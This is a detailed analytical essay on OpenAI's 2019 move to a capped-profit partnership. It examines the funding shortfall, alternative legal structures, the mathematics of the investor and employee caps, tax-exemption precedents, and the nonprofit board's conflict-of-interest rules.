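OpenAI's cash position was a little better than its net assets suggest. At the end of 2018 it held $18.9 million in cash, enough for more than four months at that year's rate of spending, and had $23.8 million in liabilities. The $1 billion announced in 2015 was only a commitment. OpenAI never had an endowment of that size, although Kahn wrote that it had been "endowed with $1 billion" and still felt it needed more.

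OpenAI (2024) disclosed that Altman and Brockman had first planned to raise $100 million, and that Musk had urged them to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless". Donors had given almost $97 million by the end of 2018, close to the original target, but OpenAI ran short because it had greatly expanded its plans.

The founders had approached rich people privately, and Brockman had found more interest in investing than in donating. His report is first-hand evidence about a small group of people, several of whom invested for a living. The founders did not make a large public appeal to see whether donors would give more, and OpenAI reported no fundraising expenses on its 2018 tax return, according to Civic Intelligence.

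Large charities can also pay for their work without relying only on donations. Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose?* (2025) notes that most American universities and hospital systems are nonprofits. They charge fees and borrow against their income. OpenAI had borrowed too. ABC News reported that the nonprofit's assets in 2016 included a $10 million loan from Altman. But OpenAI had earned nothing from its research by the end of 2018, and a commercial lender would have wanted to know how it would repay the money. It could have sold services through the nonprofit, though this would have made it a more commercial organisation. OpenAI wanted billions and had nothing to sell, so its claim about donors was probably right, although it had done little to test the claim.

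OpenAI's announcement named two of the first investors, the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation. Hoffman had helped fund OpenAI in 2015, so some of the first investment came from a person who was already willing to donate.

### Whether an existing legal form would have done

"No pre-existing legal structure we know of strikes the right balance," OpenAI wrote. It did not say which structures it had considered or what was wrong with them. It probably had expert advice, since it spent $725,000 on legal fees in 2018, including $180,000 to Adler & Colvin, a San Francisco firm that specialises in charities. Three existing legal structures came close to what it wanted.

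The founders had already spent months considering a public benefit corporation. Such a company can sell shares to investors and give them to employees, and its directors may sacrifice some profit for a public purpose. However, they must balance that purpose against the shareholders' financial interests rather than simply put it first. The shareholders elect the directors and can vote to abandon the purpose, and the public cannot sue to enforce it. The form does not limit profits, so if AGI proved as valuable as OpenAI expected, the shareholders would own almost all of the gain.

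A charity can also own an ordinary company. The Mozilla Foundation owns all of the Mozilla Corporation, which makes the Firefox web browser, so it controls the company and is entitled to its profits. This works for a business that can fund itself. But OpenAI needed outside money, and once a charity sells shares in its company, the company's directors also have duties to the new shareholders. Sutskever had raised a similar objection in 2017.

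Foundation-owned companies, which are common in Denmark, often keep the foundation in control by giving some shares more votes than others. The foundation that controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk has about three-quarters of the votes but little more than a quarter of the capital. Other investors own the rest and trade their shares on the stock market. OpenAI could have used this arrangement to raise a great deal of money without losing control. American tax law generally prevents a private foundation and its insiders from holding more than 20 percent of a company's voting shares, but the limit does not apply to public charities, and OpenAI Nonprofit filed its returns as one. But the investors' profits would have been unlimited, and the company would have had duties to them.

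| Form | Who chooses the people in charge | Limit on investors' profits | Place of the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders | None unless added | Directors balance it against shareholders' interests |
| Charity owning an ordinary company | The charity, while it has most of the votes | None unless added | Limited by directors' duties to other shareholders |
| Foundation-owned company | The foundation, through extra votes | None unless added | Limited by directors' duties to other shareholders |
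| OpenAI LP | The nonprofit, through the general partner | A cap agreed with each partner | Ahead of profit, by contract |

OpenAI did not need a partnership to cap profits, because a corporation can issue preferred shares that pay a fixed maximum and then expire. OpenAI could also have given the charity most of the votes in a public benefit corporation. The better reason for choosing a partnership is that Delaware law lets partners agree by contract to restrict or remove the fiduciary duties they would otherwise owe one another, but does not let an ordinary corporation release its directors from their duty of loyalty. A partnership therefore allowed OpenAI to tell investors in a binding document that the mission came before their money. OpenAI did not explain this in the announcement, although it is the most convincing defence of its claim about legal forms.

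Even so, the claim was too strong if OpenAI meant that it had to invent a legal form. Limited partnerships had existed for a long time, and an appeals court had accepted a charity as general partner in the 1982 Plumstead case. OpenAI combined this arrangement with a profit cap and the Charter, on a scale that was new for a research charity.

Brockman gave a looser version of the argument to the news site Vox that spring, in an interview quoted by Nonprofit Quarterly (2019). He thought that "not enough gets done in a nonprofit" and that in a for-profit "too much gets done". This is a view about how people behave in the two kinds of organisation, and changing OpenAI's legal form would not necessarily strike the right balance between them. He also acknowledged that the new structure lacked "representative governance", meaning a way for people outside Silicon Valley to have a say over AGI. Martin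 Levine, who wrote the Nonprofit Quarterly article, concluded that OpenAI's leaders did not know what would work, although they knew what would not.

### How Altman explained the plan later in 2019

The announcement did not explain how OpenAI would make the money it was offering to share. When a TechCrunch interviewer asked Altman about this in 2019, he said OpenAI had no plans to make revenue and no idea how it might one day do so. According to Benzinga, he said OpenAI had made investors a soft promise that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. The audience laughed, and Altman conceded that it sounded like an episode of *Silicon Valley*, the television comedy about start-ups.

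The answer was candid and consistent with the announcement, in which OpenAI hoped to work out how to create a return "only once we've created safe AGI". But it makes investors seem more like donors. An investor in OpenAI LP was paying for research with no business plan, much as a donor would, and also received a claim on a very large sum if the research succeeded. OpenAI was betting that this claim would attract people who would not donate the same money.

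Altman thought the sum could be large. In the January conversation he had predicted that AI would generate more economic growth than all the technology in human history so far. OpenAI told Kahn in July that AGI was certain to be worth many times the investors' cap, so most of the value would go to humanity. It was much less certain that OpenAI would build AGI, or that whoever built it could collect the value. Competition can keep a company's profits small even when its technology makes the world far richer. In that case, investors might never reach the cap, and the nonprofit would receive little or nothing above it.

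On 3 October, after Microsoft had invested $1 billion, Altman said at a TechCrunch conference in San Francisco that OpenAI would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably". Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, compared this with the charity United Way, which reported raising $4.6 billion every year. This shows that donors can give billions, but United Way collects the money for many local causes and has had more than a century to build support. Vanian also reported that Brockman called AGI "a really expensive endeavor" because of the computing it required.

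Four years later, Sutskever still gave the cost of computing as the reason for the for-profit company. In Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023), he said it would be preferable, "in a certain meaningful sense", for OpenAI to be just a nonprofit until its mission was complete, but that data centres cost a great deal. He expected OpenAI to become a nonprofit again once it had paid its investors and employees what it owed them.

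### What OpenAI promised about its work

OpenAI said in the announcement that its "day-to-day work is not changing". Its around 100 employees, who worked on capabilities (what AI systems can do), safety and policy, would continue the nonprofit's research programme "at increased pace and scale". OpenAI Nonprofit would host policy initiatives and run educational programmes such as Scholars and Fellows.

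OpenAI wrote that "today" it expected to create the most value by working only on new AI technologies, "not commercial products". The word "today" left it free to change this strategy. It also hoped to leave the question of returns until after AGI, but that hope was not binding either. OpenAI reserved the right to change the company's structure "as the world changes", but described its commitment to the mission as both legal and personal.

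The statement about products was also hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If OpenAI needed billions of dollars long before it had AGI, and had nothing to sell in the meantime, it would have to keep finding investors willing to wait. Any large investor who wanted something sooner would have a good deal of bargaining power. In July 2019, Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for commercialising technology short of AGI. Brockman told Kahn that the point of licensing some of it was to pay for building AGI.

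## How the profit cap worked

The cap limited what each partner could take out of OpenAI LP, but not how much profit the company could make. An investor who put in a sum *I* with a multiple *m* could receive at most

*m* × *I*

over the life of the partnership. OpenAI Nonprofit owned whatever remained once the partners had reached their limits. The limit was not a promise of payment, and an investor could easily receive much less, or nothing.

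OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, an example TechCrunch gave on the day of the announcement. A cap of 10 times would limit the same investor to $100 million. OpenAI did not say whether the cap included repayment of the original $10 million, but at 100 times the difference is 1 percent.

OpenAI negotiated a separate cap multiple with each limited partner in advance, and expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds as it made progress. In July, Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps from the first ones.

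### Dividing the money

Suppose a partnership has three kinds of limited partner. An early fund invested $10 million, with payouts capped at 100 times its investment, so its limit is $1 billion. A later fund invested $50 million with a cap of 10 times, so its limit is $500 million. Employees hold interests with a combined limit of $500 million, bringing the total to $2 billion. Suppose also that the partners share every payout in proportion to their limits, and that the nonprofit gets nothing until they have all reached their limits.

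| Total paid out | Early fund | Later fund | Employees | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | nothing |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million | $1 billion |
| $20 billion | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million | $18 billion |

When total payouts reach $200 million, the early fund has received ten times its investment and the later fund has only got its money back. The nonprofit receives nothing until total payouts pass $2 billion, and then it receives every additional dollar. It gets a third of a $3 billion payout and 90 percent of a $20 billion one. If *P* is the total paid out and *C* is the sum of all the partners' limits, the nonprofit receives *P* − *C* when *P* is larger than *C*, and otherwise nothing.

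The order of payment can change these figures a good deal. If the two funds shared payouts in proportion to the money they had put in, the later fund would reach its $500 million limit when the early fund had received only $100 million. The later fund's share of further payouts could then go to the nonprofit immediately, or to the other partners until they reached their limits too. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that "any excess returns" went to the nonprofit, which fits both rules.

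### When an investor reaches the limit

Suppose an investor buys a stake when the whole company is worth *V*. The investor owns the fraction *I*/*V* of it. If the company is later worth *W* and the fraction has not changed, the stake is worth *I* × *W*/*V*. This equals the limit, *m* × *I*, when

*W* = *m* × *V*.

A cap of 100 times takes effect when the company is worth 100 times what it was worth when the investor bought in, regardless of the size of the investment.

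In practice the company has to grow by more than that, because each time it sells new stakes, the old ones shrink as a percentage. If an investor keeps a fraction *r* of the original percentage, the cap takes effect when the company is worth *m* × *V*/*r*. Five later rounds that each sell 15 percent of the company would leave *r* at 0.85⁵, or about 0.44. The company would then have to be worth about 225 times *V* for the cap to take effect.

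Khosla Ventures, one of the first investors, put in $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion, for 5 percent of the company, according to *OpenAI’s original VC bet* (Lazarus, 2026). If it had the 100-times cap that OpenAI announced for the first round, it could receive at most $5 billion. Its stake would be worth that much when OpenAI was worth $100 billion without dilution, or about $225 billion with the dilution in the example above.

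This calculation uses the market value of a stake, while the cap applied to money the partnership paid out. An investor's stake could be worth 100 times what they paid for it before they had received a dollar from OpenAI LP. But the cap also limited the stake's price, because a sensible buyer would not pay more than the total payments the cap still allowed.

A 100-fold return is easier to judge as a yearly growth rate. Money that grows to *m* times its original size in *t* years grows at a yearly rate of *m*^(1/*t*) − 1.

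| Multiple | Reached in 5 years | Reached in 10 years | Reached in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 58% a year | 26% a year | 12% a year |
| 20 times | 82% a year | 35% a year | 16% a year |
| 100 times | 151% a year | 58% a year | 26% a year |

American shares have returned about 10 percent a year over the long run, so an investor who waited twenty years to receive the full 100 times their investment would still have done far better than an ordinary shareholder. But because the first-round cap was a fixed sum, the annual return it allowed fell the longer OpenAI took to pay. An investor capped at 10 times who waited twenty years would have earned little more than an ordinary shareholder while taking far more risk. Some later agreements addressed this by raising the cap every year.

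### The first investors

OpenAI did not announce how much it raised in the first round. Khosla's $50 million is the only individual amount an investor has made public. Reid Hoffman's foundation also invested. Because it is a charity, any return would have to stay in charitable use and could not go to Hoffman.

A later court exhibit allows an estimate of the rest. The technology news site GeekWire reported that Microsoft's $1 billion, agreed in July 2019, made up 85 percent of the limited partners' contributions. The total was therefore about $1.18 billion, with about $176 million coming from partners other than Microsoft. Khosla Ventures supplied more than a quarter of that $176 million. The estimate is rough because the 85 percent is rounded and "contributed" may include money promised but not yet paid.

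It also suggests that OpenAI raised much less than it wanted. According to GeekWire, Kevin Scott of Microsoft testified that he learned at a dinner that OpenAI was seeking $500 million under a "capped profit" structure, which he had never seen before and found "surprising and interesting". If he remembered the figure correctly, OpenAI got about a third of it from investors other than Microsoft. Altman similarly recalled in a text message of October 2022 that Hoffman "supported us in a moment where no one else would", according to the court record quoted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026).

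Altman took no direct stake. He confirmed in court that he has an indirect one through Y Combinator, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

If all the early investors had a multiple of 100, their limits totaled about $17.6 billion. Microsoft's multiple was 20, according to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes, so the limit on its $1 billion investment was $20 billion. Microsoft's investment therefore put more money ahead of the nonprofit than the whole first round had, despite the lower multiple. The nonprofit's position depended on the sum of all the limits, which grew with every new investment even when the multiple fell.

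Investors' limits thus totaled roughly $38 billion in the summer of 2019, before counting employees. Altman seems to have used a much larger number in November 2018. According to the same filing, Scott told Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that month that returns under the new structure were "capped at $500B", and Altman said that anything above $500 billion would go to the charity. Heath's article presents this as the limit on Microsoft's own investment, which cannot be right if Microsoft's limit was $20 billion. It was more likely a total for the whole company. But a $500 million round at 100 times produces a limit of only $50 billion, so Altman was either considering a higher multiple or leaving room for employees and many later investors.

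### Employees' capped interests

OpenAI also capped employees' returns, but its announcement did not give a number. The formula *m* × *I* does not work for employees because they contribute labour instead of money. Their limit needs a different starting point, such as the value of an employee's interest in the company on the day OpenAI granted it.

OpenAI's staff came to hold what it called profit participation units. According to Sherwood News, these entitled holders to a share of profits, and OpenAI offered them instead of the stock grants and options usual at technology companies. By 2023, outsiders comparing OpenAI's job offers described a limit of ten times the units' original value. On those terms, an employee who received units worth $300,000 could collect at most $3 million. OpenAI did not publish this limit, and people who joined in 2019 may have had different terms.

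Employees could make money by selling their units before OpenAI made a profit. In 2023 OpenAI arranged for outside investors to buy units from some of its roughly 400 staff, at a price that valued the company at about $27 billion, according to The Information. That was 27 times the valuation at which Khosla Ventures had invested four years earlier. Because the money came from the buyers, employees could become rich while the partnership had little or nothing to distribute. The buyers acquired the units' claim on future profits.

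In November 2023, when Microsoft was preparing to hire most of OpenAI's staff, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated that paying them for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Ilya Sutskever's vested interest. Heath infers that Sutskever's interest was worth $4 billion. These estimates are market values, not limits on what employees could receive, but they suggest that employees accounted for a large part of what OpenAI would have to pay before the nonprofit received any excess.

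Altman told the jury that he donated $3.75 million to the nonprofit when it began and then gave early employees "a multiple of that" in equity he held. This was probably equity in other companies, since the nonprofit had no shares.

### Whether 100 times was a real limit

OpenAI defended the figure by citing the risk investors were taking and its expectation that it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe them. In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, Irpan (2020) restated the second point as a claim that success would bring in far more than 100 times the investment.

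Investors took a real risk. Vinod Khosla, the founder of Khosla Ventures, called OpenAI "almost impossible to diligence", meaning that an investor could hardly check its prospects, according to Fortune (2023). He later told Fortune (2026) that the investment was twice as large as any first investment he had made in 40 years, and the only one for which he had sent his own investors a letter of apology, admitting "how foolhardy this looks". He said this after the investment had succeeded, when it made him look bold, but he would have had little reason to apologize if the deal had seemed safe at the time.

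Khosla's motives are a weaker justification for a cap as high as 100 times the investment. Lazarus reported that Khosla also wanted to stop Chinese companies from dominating AI and to see the technology spread widely, so he might have accepted a lower cap. Hoffman's foundation might have accepted one too, because it had charitable aims.

TechCrunch reported complaints that a cap of 100 times was "limited" in name only, and thought a multiple of 10 or 20 could have achieved many of the same goals. It compared OpenAI's talk of the value of AGI to a sales pitch for land on Mars. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote in an internal email of 14 July 2019 that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies, and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She was probably referring to Microsoft's own $20 billion limit, in which case she doubted that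 even one of the multiples TechCrunch had suggested was much of a constraint.

Hood could also be relaxed about the cap because, GeekWire reported, she expected Microsoft to earn far more from selling cloud computing if OpenAI succeeded than from any capped return. The cap applied to a partner's interest in OpenAI LP, not to what that partner earned as a supplier.

Much of the disagreement is about how likely an extreme success was. Suppose an investor buys in at a valuation of $1 billion, expects no dilution, and thinks the following outcomes are possible. The probabilities are invented.

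| Outcome | Probability | Company's value | Return without a cap | Return with a cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 90% | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Successful business | 8% | $10 billion | 10 times | 10 times |
| One of the largest companies | 1.9% | $100 billion | 100 times | 100 times |
| AGI | 0.1% | $10 trillion | 10,000 times | 100 times |

Without a cap, the investor's average return is 0.8 + 1.9 + 10, or 12.7 times the investment. With the cap, it is 0.8 + 1.9 + 0.1, or 2.8 times. The cap changes the payout in only 1 case in 1,000, but it moves 78 percent of the stake's average value to the nonprofit.

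A lower cap would have been hard to sell to this investor. With a cap of 20 times the investment, the average return falls to 1.2 times, and with a cap of 10 times the investor only breaks even and earns nothing for the years of waiting. These figures support OpenAI's position over TechCrunch's. But if the chance of the $10 trillion outcome is one in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, the 100-times cap removes less than 4 percent of the average value, and it is nearly right to call it a limit in name only. People could therefore sincerely see the cap as a large gift to humanity if they expected AGI soon, or see almost nothing in it if they thought AGI was remote. The calculation also leaves out competition, which could have kept OpenAI's profits small even after AGI.

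OpenAI's later valuations suggest that an early investor could reach the cap. At the 2023 valuation of $27 billion, a first-round investor was still far below it. By March 2026 OpenAI was worth around $852 billion, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI and Microsoft have capped total revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion*. At that valuation, Khosla Ventures' 5 percent stake, if undiluted, would be worth $42.6 billion, more than eight times its $5 billion limit. The stake would have stayed under the cap only if dilution had reduced it to less than 0.6 percent of the company.

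By then the caps no longer applied to investors, because OpenAI had announced in December 2024 that it would unwind them. The comparison still shows that the critics of 2019 underestimated the caps, which would have seriously constrained the first investors within about seven years if they had lasted.

### Incentives below and near the limit

An investor whose returns are well below the cap has the same incentives as any shareholder. The investor gets the usual share of every extra dollar paid out, and so wants OpenAI to grow, charge more and beat its competitors. Musk's adviser Birchall had seen this in the 2018 term sheet. In a message reproduced by Lawler (2026), in *Here’s how Gabe Newell and Hideo Kojima ended up*, he doubted that anyone could tell a story about the company that did not involve "investors being very focused on ROI", or return on investment. The first investors had these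 incentives until OpenAI was worth at least $100 billion, so the cap could do little to protect its research from commercial pressure in its early years, when it was short of money and investors had the most influence.

An investor already on course to reach the cap gains nothing from further growth but can still lose money if the company's value falls. Suppose the early fund expects to receive exactly its $1 billion limit, and OpenAI is considering a gamble with equal chances of doubling or halving all future payouts. An ordinary shareholder expecting $1 billion would come out ahead on average, with $1.25 billion. The fund would receive either $1 billion or $500 million, an average of $750 million, so it would oppose the gamble. An investor close to the cap behaves more like a lender, who wants to be repaid but doesn't benefit if the borrower becomes richer.

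The cap could make investors more cautious about a dangerous technology just as that technology became very valuable. But a fixed limit also gives investors a reason to want profits sooner, because $1 billion after ten years is a much better return than the same amount after twenty. An investor might oppose a risky new project and still press OpenAI to sell its existing products faster. Employees whose units had reached their limit would have a financial reason to sell the units and leave, unless OpenAI granted them new ones.

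The nonprofit, by contrast, had a financial incentive to gamble. Suppose the invented partnership, with limits of $2 billion in total, must choose between a certain payout of $2 billion and a one-in-ten chance of $20 billion. Both pay $2 billion on average. The nonprofit receives nothing from the certain payout, but the gamble gives it a one-in-ten chance of $18 billion, or $1.8 billion on average. A charity that cared only about its income would take the gamble. OpenAI Nonprofit was supposed to decide according to its mission instead, and only directors without a financial stake could vote on payouts to investors and employees.

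Investors also gain a reason to renegotiate the cap as their returns approach it. Raising the limit from 100 to 200 times the original investment is worth almost nothing to an investor whose stake has doubled, but could be worth billions to one whose stake has grown a hundredfold. OpenAI could offer a higher limit in return for new money or investors' consent to other changes, at the expense of the nonprofit, which would wait longer for its first dollar.

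## The nonprofit board's control and the rules on conflicts of interest

The nonprofit's board decided whether OpenAI LP paid money out and on what terms it raised more. If investors close to their caps asked for higher ones, the board would have to decide, though some directors worked for the company and were allowed to own part of it. OpenAI tried to address these potential conflicts through a chain of legal control and two rules on conflicts of interest.

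### From the board to the partnership

In its paperwork for investors and employees, OpenAI called the nonprofit itself the general partner. Strictly, one more company stood in between. OpenAI's *Related Organizations and Unrelated Partnerships* (2022), a schedule to the charity's tax return for 2021, gives the order:

1. OpenAI, Inc., the charity, governed by its board.
2. OpenAI GP, L.L.C., which the charity controlled and which was the general partner.
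3. OpenAI LP, which OpenAI GP controlled.
4. OpenAI LLC, a further company under OpenAI LP.

The group kept growing. When he first sued in 2024, Musk named at least five OpenAI companies besides the charity.

OpenAI GP was a "disregarded entity", meaning the IRS treated it as part of the charity. It was probably created to protect the charity from the capped-profit company's debts. Similarly, if a company Ana owned had been the bakery's general partner, creditors could normally have pursued that company, but not Ana, for the bakery's unpaid bills.

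To stop OpenAI LP from releasing a model, the directors would vote, the charity would instruct OpenAI GP, which it owned, and OpenAI GP would give the order to the partnership's managers. Investors and employees had no role in this process. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 states that no outsider had to approve the board's decisions. A limited partner who disliked a decision could not overrule the directors, vote them out, or demand a payout.

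The limited partners still had influence because the company needed them. An investor could refuse to join the next funding round, and a researcher could leave. Each partner's cap was also set by contract, so the board probably could not have lowered it without that partner's consent.

The board's power over OpenAI LP came from managing the partnership and did not require majority ownership. It would have had the same power with a share of 1 percent. In its 2020 tax return, the charity answered "no" when asked whether it had a "controlled entity", which under tax law would have meant owning more than half of a partnership's profits or capital. In *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (2024), the law scholars Ellen Aprill, Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz wrote that they did not know what share of OpenAI LP the general partner owned.

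OpenAI's *Our structure* says the nonprofit has always governed and controlled the for-profit. The filings support this as a description of legal control, but they give less reason to think the directors had the time, information and independence to use their power.

### What the charity gave and what it received

OpenAI reported in its 2020 tax return, reproduced by the data site Siviq, that the charity had "contributed assets to OpenAI, LP". The charity also licensed technology to the partnership. According to the charity's tax filings, the licence was appraised and independent directors approved it.

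The charity's balance sheet gives little idea of what the transferred staff and research were worth. Net assets rose in 2019 by the year's surplus of $28.6 million, with no visible reduction from the transfer. Accountants generally do not count research an organisation has developed itself as an asset, and they do not count its staff. Spending, a better guide to how much moved, fell from $51.5 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, and the charity had only 11 employees in 2020. The first investors bought into OpenAI LP at a valuation of $1 billion. Apart from their cash, the company had little to justify that valuation except the people and research from the charity.

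The price of the licence mattered because some directors could profit from a low one. Federal tax rules presume that a charity's deal with insiders is fair, unless shown otherwise, if people without a conflict approve it, rely on suitable comparisons and record their reasons. An appraisal and a vote by independent directors fit that procedure, but they do not guarantee a good price. *Whole Hospital Joint Ventures*, an IRS training text by Salins, Kindell and Friedlander, warned that valuations can rest on "questionable or unstated assumptions" and advised examiners to look for what the parties knew at the time. An appraiser in 2019 had no revenue to work from and could not have known how well OpenAI's later models would do, so OpenAI's eventual success does not show that the licence was underpriced.

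In return, the charity got control of the company and a claim on everything above the caps. It got little cash in the early years, reporting no royalties in 2020 and no dividends from related companies in 2021. In 2021 it shared facilities and other assets worth $3.6 million with OpenAI LP, as well as paid staff worth $211,000, both at fair market value.

### Why tax law made control important

The IRS treats a partnership's activities as the partners' own. OpenAI relied on this in its 2020 return, where the charity listed the language model GPT-3 among its own research accomplishments, achieved "through its control of OpenAI, L.P." It would otherwise have had little AI research to report, since $10.25 million of the $10.9 million it spent directly on its programmes that year was grants to other organisations, including $10 million to a charity called UBI Charitable. But under the same principle,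 the IRS could withdraw the charity's tax exemption if OpenAI LP existed mainly to enrich its investors.

The closest official guidance is the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 98-15* (1998), which considers two imaginary nonprofit hospitals. Each put its whole operation into a company that it owned jointly with a for-profit hospital business. One kept its tax exemption because it chose three of the company's five board members, the company's binding documents put the community's health ahead of profit, and an unrelated firm ran the hospital from day to day.

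The second hospital lost its exemption. It chose only three of six board members, so it needed the agreement of at least one investor appointee to start a new service. The documents imposed no charitable duty. A subsidiary of the investor managed the hospital, could renew its own contract, and needed the board's approval only for "unusually large" contracts.

| | Hospital that kept its exemption | Hospital that lost it | OpenAI LP |
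|---|---|---|---|
| Who was in charge | Board with 3 of 5 members chosen by the charity | Board with 3 of 6 members chosen by the charity | The charity's board, through the general partner |
| Mission ahead of profit | Yes | No | Yes |
| Charity's directors with interests on the private side | None | Not stated | A minority allowed |
| Day-to-day managers | Unrelated firm | Investor's subsidiary | OpenAI's executives, three of them directors of the charity |
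| Division of profits | In proportion to contributions | In proportion to contributions | Partners up to their caps, then the charity |

OpenAI Nonprofit had more formal control than the first hospital, because investors chose none of the people in charge, but it was weaker on conflicts of interest. None of the first hospital's directors had an interest in the for-profit partner, and nobody had promised the decision-makers a job or other inducement if the deal went through. Brockman and Sutskever sat on OpenAI Nonprofit's board, wrote the announcement of the new company and worked for that company. The first hospital also received a share equal in value to what it had put in, while OpenAI Nonprofit had to wait for payment until every other partner had been paid in full.

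These differences did not automatically endanger OpenAI's exemption, because the IRS was describing one arrangement it would accept and it weighs all the facts of each case. But they weaken the comparison with the Plumstead Theatre Society. According to Salins and colleagues, the Tax Court approved the society's partnership partly because the society did not have to repay the investors from its own funds and none of the investors had any involvement in the society. If Brockman or Sutskever held an interest in OpenAI LP, OpenAI could not have said that its limited partners had no involvement in the nonprofit.

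Courts have also looked beyond formal titles. In the Housing Pioneers case of the 1990s, a charity that had become a general partner with a 1 percent share and no management responsibilities failed to qualify for tax exemption. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 2004-51* (2004) summarises two later hospital cases. In *Redlands*, the Tax Court asked whether the charity had enough "formal or informal control" to ensure that the partnership served charitable purposes. In *St. David's*, an appeals court held that a charity should lose its exemption if it "cedes control to the for-profit entity", however much good the partnership does.

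OpenAI described its own safeguards in the charity's return for 2021:

- The charity controlled the partnership through the general partner.
- The partnership agreement gave the charity's purposes priority over maximising other partners' profits.
- The partnership could not engage in activities that would jeopardise the charity's exemption.
- Contracts with the charity had to be at arm's length or on terms more favourable to it.

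The main strengths of the hospital that kept its exemption were its control and the priority given to its mission. The other two safeguards closely resemble terms in the 2004 ruling on a university and a company that jointly ran video seminars for schoolteachers. The university could share control of that business equally because the seminars were an insubstantial part of its work. OpenAI had moved nearly all of its work into the partnership, so it could not safely have shared control equally.

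OpenAI acknowledged in the same statement that it had no written policy on joint ventures. It cited the safeguards instead, a reasonable answer for a charity with one large partnership. However, Fortune (2024) reported that by October 2024 some nonprofit tax experts thought OpenAI might have reached or exceeded the limits of its structure.

### The board and its two rules

OpenAI's page lists eight directors as of 11 March 2019. Three worked for OpenAI LP: Sutskever, Altman and Brockman, who was also chairman of the board. The other five were Adam D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Tasha McCauley. Press reports from that week list Sue Yoon instead of Zilis, whom the page now lists. According to a footnote on the page, the list shows the board on that date and doesn't include later changes. The charity's return for 2020 also lists Zilis as a director.

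OpenAI announced two rules for the board:

1. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time.
2. Only directors without such stakes could vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests and the nonprofit's mission might conflict, including any decision to pay investors and employees.

Only a minority of directors could hold stakes, which meant at most three on a board of eight. At least five could therefore vote on a payout. If five voted and a simple majority was enough, three directors could approve or block it.

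The limit on stakes also helped with decisions that nobody had classed as a conflict, because directors with stakes could vote on those but were outnumbered. This protection depended on keeping the board large enough. If three of eight directors held stakes and two of the other five resigned, the three would make up half the board. One of them would then have to give up a stake or a seat, unless the board found a new director without a stake. OpenAI did not say how quickly this would have to happen.

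The conflict-of-interest rules covered directors' financial interests but not their independence from management. If the board had to decide whether OpenAI LP should pay a spare $300 million to partners or spend it on safety research, an employee-director with an interest in the partnership would have to abstain. Altman could vote if he had no stake, even though he ran the company, had recruited its investors and needed to keep its employees happy.

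### What counted as a stake

OpenAI did not define "financial stakes" in the announcement or explain how it would treat indirect ones. Hoffman's charitable foundation was among the first investors, and Altman has an indirect interest through Y Combinator. The table is based on the assumptions that Brockman and Sutskever held interests as employees in March 2019 and that Altman already had his indirect interest.

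| What counts as a stake | Directors with stakes | Directors free to vote |
|---|---|---|
| Direct interests only | Brockman, Sutskever | 6 |
| Direct interests and Hoffman's foundation | Brockman, Sutskever, Hoffman | 5 |
| Direct interests, Hoffman's foundation and Altman's interest through Y Combinator | Brockman, Sutskever, Hoffman, Altman | 4 |

On the broadest definition, OpenAI would have broken its own rule on the day it announced it.

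There is a good case for leaving Hoffman out, because he could not keep any of the foundation's return and had given money to OpenAI when it offered no return. But a person can want a foundation to do well without profiting personally, and its board members have a duty to look after its investments. A director in that position might find it hard to vote against a payout.

The IRS took a stricter approach to indirect interests in its 1998 hospital ruling. The first hospital's directors had no interests even under the tax rules on "attribution", which treat people as owning what their close relatives own and their share of what a partnership or trust holds. Those rules would probably cover Altman's interest if he held it through an investment fund, but probably not Hoffman's foundation, since he had no personal claim on its assets.

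OpenAI seems to have defined "independent" directors narrowly. In a 2024 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, Chan Loui said that OpenAI used the term for directors with no equity in OpenAI. She noted that critics had objected to applying this definition to Altman because he had many interests in OpenAI's partners. Wiblin replied that it was hard to call Altman independent of OpenAI in the ordinary sense of the word.

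The conflict-of-interest rules covered stakes in OpenAI LP, but OpenAI did not mention stakes in its suppliers, customers or competitors. The rules also could not deal with loyalty to another person. Musk had asked Zilis in 2018 to stay close to OpenAI and keep information coming, and a rule about owning part of OpenAI LP would not have prevented this.

Pay from the charity also did not count as a stake. Zilis received $200,000 from it in 2020, while the other four outside directors received nothing. On its tax return for that year, OpenAI counted only four of its eight directors as independent under the form's test, which considers pay and business dealings. These were probably the four unpaid outside directors. A board could therefore have a majority of directors without stakes but not a majority who were independent by the IRS's definition.

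### Who identified conflicts, and what the directors knew

Nearly any important decision at OpenAI LP could involve a conflict between profit and the mission. Launching a product might bring in money but create risks, and publishing research might help the public but also a competitor. A broad reading of "may conflict" would stop directors with financial stakes from voting on almost anything, while a narrow one would exclude them from little more than votes on payouts. OpenAI did not say who would decide which reading applied.

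The charity had a written conflict-of-interest policy, and directors had to disclose their interests every year. For 2018, OpenAI reported that its chief operating officer reminded directors of the policy and answered their questions. By the 2021 return, the secretary did this. In 2020 Chris Clark held both positions and was also treasurer. He received $50,000 from the charity and $302,538 from related organisations, so about 86 percent of his pay came from the companies that the board was supposed to control. The general counsel, David Lansky, received $305,955 from related organisations and nothing from the charity.

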